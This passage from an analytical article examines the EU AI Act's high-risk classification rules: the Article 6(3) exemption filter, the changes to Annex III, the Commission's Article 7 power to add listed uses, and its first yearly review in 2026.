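A harmless tool could match a listed use, and changing individual entries could not solve this general problem. The Council proposed in 2022 to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament preferred a test of significant risk. A provider claiming an exemption under that test would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. In September 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations asked lawmakers to drop the exemptions because they would let companies decide whether the rules applied to them.

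The final Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. At least one of four conditions must apply:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by polishing the language of a finished document;
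- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review, as when software checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating the files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of the filter's conditions it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, economic situation, health or behaviour. This exception removes most of the filter's effect in the most disputed cases. Software that ranks job applicants evaluates them from their data, so its provider cannot avoid high-risk status by calling the ranking preparatory. A credit score evaluates someone's economic situation, so the filter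 does little for the lenders who had complained. The filter mainly exempts tools that handle documents without evaluating the people in them.

The boundary is still uncertain, for example when a program summarises an asylum seeker's interview for the official deciding the claim. Translating the interview would normally be preparatory, but a summary leaves things out. If it omits the one detail that makes the applicant's story credible, it may influence the decision more than any score would. Whether the program evaluates the applicant, and so profiles them, depends on what it does with the interview.

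In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights called for a narrow reading of the filter and warned that a broad one could create a loophole. The agency had interviewed people who develop and use AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. The concern is reasonable because the provider first judges whether its own system is exempt and has a financial interest in the answer. No outside body has to approve the exemption before the product goes on sale.

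A provider that relies on the filter must document its assessment, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in the EU database. The 2026 omnibus kept these duties, but providers no longer have to register a short summary of their grounds for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. The public can still see which condition a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies. This weakens outside scrutiny, and writing the summary would have taken little work, since providers must document the full assessment anyway.

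The omnibus did not change Article 6(3) itself. Its three new paragraphs elsewhere in Article 6 mostly concern the narrower meaning of "safety component".

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and released a draft in May. When lawmakers adopted the omnibus in July, they cited delayed guidance as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Final guidelines would not bind the courts, but they would help classify cases like the asylum summary.

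### The two lists compared

The 2024 annex has 25 entries, up from 21 in 2021. Law enforcement and migration fell from 11 entries to nine, so they no longer make up a majority. Part of that drop comes only from redrafting, because lawmakers moved emotion recognition to area 1 and rearranged the entries on predicting crime. The wording changes in the table follow the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

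| Area | 2021 | 2024 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | 1 | 3 | Added categorisation by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition; excluded checks that only confirm a claimed identity |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | 1 | 1 | Added critical digital infrastructure |
| 3. Education | 2 | 4 | Added assessing the level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests |
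| 4. Employment | 2 | 2 | Limited job advertising to targeted advertisements, and task allocation to systems that use behaviour or traits; added decisions on terms of work |
| 5. Essential services | 3 | 4 | Added life and health insurance, the classification of emergency calls and patient triage; replaced the small-provider exception for credit scoring with one for fraud detection |
| 6. Law enforcement | 7 | 5 | Removed deepfake detection and crime analytics; merged and narrowed the entries on predicting offences |
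| 7. Migration, asylum and borders | 4 | 4 | Removed document checks; added detecting, recognising or identifying people |
| 8. Justice and democracy | 1 | 2 | Added influencing elections and voters; extended the courts entry to alternative dispute resolution |
| **Total** | **21** | **25** | |

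## Article 7 and the power to add uses

In the memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the European Commission wrote that the rules should adapt "as the technology evolves and new concerning situations emerge". For Annex III, it relied on Article 7, which allowed it to add uses by delegated act. Delegated acts let the Commission amend non-essential parts of an EU law unless Parliament or the Council objects. This is usually much faster than passing new legislation, which took more than three years for the Act itself.

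To be added, a new use had to fall within one of the eight areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great, in severity and probability, as the risk from systems already on the list.

Software that ranks prospective tenants for landlords, for example, could probably have met both conditions. Renting a home plausibly counts as access to an essential private service, which would put the software in area 5. The Commission would then have compared its risk with that of listed uses such as credit scoring, where a bad score can also keep people from getting something they need. If it judged the risks equal, it could have added tenant ranking to the list.

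The second condition did not specify which listed use a new one had to match. The 2021 list ranged from software that predicts who will offend to software that checks travel documents. Far more new uses would have qualified if they only had to match the least dangerous entry rather than a typical one. Lawmakers later raised the minimum by deleting some of the least dangerous entries, but the 2024 text still does not specify which entry sets the standard.

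### The factors in Article 7(2)

To compare risks, the Commission had to consider factors that closely followed the ten criteria its staff had used to draw up the list. Article 7(2) combined severity and scale, dropped the criterion on whether a system could cause several kinds of harm, and added the system's intended purpose. It was also stricter, because it never counted outcomes that affected people's health or safety as easily reversible and did not count the right to sue for damages as an effective remedy.

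The wording on past harm changed more. The proposal referred to harm, or significant concerns about harm, "as demonstrated by reports or documented allegations submitted to national competent authorities". It is unclear whether the court rulings and research behind the original list would have counted if nobody had sent them to an authority. The 2024 Act solved this by also accepting "other reports".

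### How a delegated act takes effect

Article 73 of the proposal required the Commission to notify Parliament and the Council simultaneously once it had adopted a delegated act. Each then had three months to object, and either could extend the period by another three. A new entry took effect only once that period had passed without an objection, or once both had told the Commission they would not object. Either institution could also revoke the power at any time, but entries already in force would stay valid.

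Parliament or the Council could reject a new entry but could not rewrite it. Under the EU Treaty, an objection needs the votes of more than half of all members in Parliament, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so a single government could not block an addition.

Article 7 allowed the Commission only to add uses. Rewording an entry, removing one that had turned out to be harmless, or creating a ninth area required new legislation.

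### The limit in the Treaty

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to delegate the power to change only its "non-essential elements". The law must also define the power's objectives, content, scope and duration. According to the EU's Court of Justice, an element is essential if deciding it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. In 2012 the Court annulled rules on EU sea border patrols on this ground, partly because they gave border guards powers to apprehend people and seize vessels.

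On that test, deciding that AI in policing or employment needs heavy regulation looks like a political choice, while adding one more use within employment looks much less like one. The Treaty also requires the scope of the power to be defined, and the fixed areas help to do that. Without them, the only limit on additions would be the comparison of risks, which depends heavily on the Commission's judgement. A power to add areas would not necessarily be unlawful, but it would be easier to challenge.

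### Two opposite criticisms

EDRi and ALLAI criticised the fixed areas because AI could cause serious harm in a field the drafters had not foreseen, and the Commission could not respond by delegated act. Parliament agreed, and in its June 2023 position it voted to let the Commission add and modify areas as well as uses, so it evidently thought the Treaty allowed this.

Some governments, including Slovakia's, questioned how much power the Commission would hold. A new entry on the list can cost every provider of the listed system thousands of euros, and the governments could not amend its wording.

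These objections conflict, because letting the Commission change the areas would have made its power much broader. The worry about too much power is fairly weak while the areas are fixed, since the Commission can only add uses within areas the legislature has already chosen. The worry about unforeseen harms is stronger, but it is at least as good a reason to create a quick legislative procedure for changing the areas as to let the Commission change them alone.

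### What the 2024 Act changed

Lawmakers kept the fixed areas and widened the Commission's power within them. The table compares the proposal with the final rules on delegation and review, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 97* and *Article 112*.

| | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Adding uses within an area | Yes | Yes |
| Rewording listed uses | No | Yes |
| Removing uses | No | Yes, under a separate test |
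| Adding or extending areas | No | No, but the Commission must review the need by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that |
| Length of the power | Indefinite | Five years from 1 August 2024, renewed automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this |
| Consulting national experts | Not in the article on delegation | Required before each delegated act |
| Yearly review of uses | Yes | Yes, with the findings sent to Parliament and the Council |

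The 2024 Act kept the proposal's yearly review, extended it to the list of banned practices, and required the Commission's AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for judging risk.

The Council had asked for the power to remove uses in its position of December 2022. The test for removing a use is much stricter than the test for adding one. Holistic AI's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* reproduces the final text, which allows removal only if the use no longer poses any significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The second condition will be hard to meet unless another law already provides similar protection, because removing a use always frees providers from some duties. A use that proved only half as risky as the others in its area would probably have to stay on the list.

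Lawmakers also added three factors to Article 7(2): the data the system processes, how far it acts autonomously and whether a human can override it, and the benefits of using it. The benefits factor is odd because the test is whether a new use is as risky as the listed ones, and a large benefit does not reduce the risk. It mostly gives providers an argument for keeping useful but dangerous systems off the list. The reversibility factor has also become less informative, because harm to fundamental rights now never counts as easily reversible and most of Annex III concerns fundamental rights.

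### The first review

The Commission published its first yearly review on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. The review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), proposed no change to Annex III but marked several uses for monitoring. The Commission had gathered most of the evidence a year earlier, from governments, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

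The AI Office consulted governments in May and June 2025 through subgroups of the AI Board, the body in which member states coordinate their work on the Act. Many saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They mainly argued that it was too early to judge, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the Commission had not issued its guidelines on classification.

The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Around 20% of respondents wanted new uses, broader entries or possibly new areas. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the results show roughly how many respondents asked for changes but provide little evidence of how many were satisfied.

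The incident data came mainly from an OECD monitor that uses AI to collect reports from public sources, chiefly the media. It contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 10% concerned products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Others involved missing labels on deepfakes or had caused no harm yet. That left around 30% for closer study, of which a third, or roughly 380 incidents, fell within the areas of Annex III. A "substantial portion" of these probably matched a listed use already, such as scanning CVs or flagging people on housing benefits for fraud.

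The European Commission acknowledged that the data were incomplete and unverified, that many incidents came from outside Europe, and that the summaries were often too short to classify, so it gave few exact proportions. News coverage is a poor guide to the harms that Annex III mostly addresses. A fake video of a politician attracts reporters, but a tenant rejected by a program may never find out that a program was involved. The lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that a use is safe, although the Commission cited this lack when deciding that most AI tools for independent learners were less risky than the listed uses.

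The table shows other suggestions that the Commission considered.

| Suggested use | Raised by | Commission's response |
|---|---|---|
| Screening tenants, or customers for telecoms and utilities | Consultation respondents | Monitor; the guidelines may clarify some cases |
| Motor, home, disability and professional liability insurance | Consultation respondents | Monitor; the guidelines may clarify some cases |
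| Collecting and enforcing debts | Consultation respondents | Could fall within area 5 or 8; monitor |
| Infrastructure systems that are not safety components | Consultation respondents | Monitor how widely they are used and what harm they cause |
| Granting driving, firearms or explosives permits | One member state | "Scant evidence" of high risk; monitor |

In July 2026, two months after the Commission found scant evidence about permits, the European Parliament and Council used them as an example in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus. They wrote that biased tools for assessing permit or licence applications can restrict people's rights or effectively exclude certain groups from public services. The example suggests that lawmakers took the risk more seriously than the Commission had, though it is not evidence of how often such harm occurs.

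The Commission set a high standard of proof, requiring a "demonstrable and comparable risk" and ruling out public concern alone, although Article 7(2) also requires it to consider significant concerns about harm that has not yet occurred. Its staff were less demanding in 2021, when they proposed listing infrastructure without pointing to existing use or past harm. *Recital 52*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the original list and any later amendments as resting on the same methodology and criteria, so the lawmakers intended the same approach to both. Some caution is understandable before the rules apply, but if the Commission keeps waiting for recorded harm, it will hold uses that the drafters overlooked in 2021 to a higher standard than the ones they included.

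### Chatbots, deepfakes and traffic cameras

One member state asked whether chatbots that offer therapy or emotional support should be classed as high-risk, and many consultation respondents raised similar concerns. Existing rules already cover some of these chatbots. A chatbot sold to treat depression is probably a medical device, one that harmfully manipulates its users may be banned, and one that reads their emotions may fall under the entry in area 1. Most of the remaining chatbots, which are sold as wellbeing tools, fit no listed use.

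The Commission's report did not apply the two conditions to chatbots that offer emotional support. It noted that most of them matched no listed *use*, but Article 7 first requires them to fall within a listed *area*. None of the eight areas covers health as such. Emotional support might count as an essential service under area 5, but that area mainly concerns who gets access to a service, and the chatbot is itself the service. If area 5 does not cover these chatbots, the Commission could not list them even with strong evidence that they harm people, and new legislation would be needed. In the meantime, the Commission pointed to the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which does little for users who chose the chatbot knowing what it was.

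Political deepfakes clearly meet the first condition, because the heading of area 8 covers democratic processes. The Commission found a significant number of political disinformation incidents, mostly involving fake videos or images, that did not clearly match a listed use. The nearest entry covers systems *intended* to influence elections or voters, but a propagandist can make a fake video with an ordinary image generator. The Commission did not decide whether the risk was high enough. It referred to the Act's labelling rules and to other laws on platforms and political advertising, and left the scope of the existing entry to be settled in its guidelines.

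A new entry might not help much. It would not cover general-purpose generators, for the same reason, and people who spread disinformation are unlikely to carry out a conformity assessment. Lawmakers addressed a similar problem in the omnibus by banning AI that generates non-consensual intimate images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers systems for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable result, if the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. The Commission had also identified this gap in its May report, but only the legislature could close it, because the Commission cannot amend the list of banned practices.

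The Commission completed the test for cameras that detect traffic offences. These cameras meet the first condition because they belong to area 6, law enforcement. They fail the second because traffic violations are typically administrative offences, which have less intrusive consequences than criminal ones. The Commission compared the cameras with the other uses in area 6, which suggests that it assesses a new use against others in the same area, at least in policing.

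The conclusion is sensible for traffic fines. A faulty camera can affect thousands of drivers, but a wrongly issued fine costs each of them relatively little. The Commission applied the same reasoning to cameras that monitor crowd density at public events, saying they ensured safety "without direct effect on fundamental rights". This is less convincing when the event is a protest, because even a system that only counts heads could discourage people from attending if they don't know what it records.

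### Since the first review

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act on Annex III or carried out a second review, although it had said its next assessment was due that year. The omnibus left Articles 7 and 112 unchanged and amended Article 97 only to cover new delegated powers elsewhere in the Act.

Lawmakers set the first review of the Annex III areas for August 2028, expecting the rules for Annex III systems to have applied for two years by then. The omnibus made this timetable less useful by postponing the rules to December 2027 without moving the review, which leaves only eight months of experience to draw on.

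It is also unclear whether the Commission can add a use before the rules apply. Under Article 97, its power to do so began on 1 August 2024, but Article 7 is in the part of the Act that lawmakers postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives 2 December 2027 as its start date for Annex III systems. The lawmakers exempted the Commission's duty to issue guidelines from the delay, but not Article 7. If the later date applies, the Commission will have only 20 months to add uses before the power's first five-year term ends.
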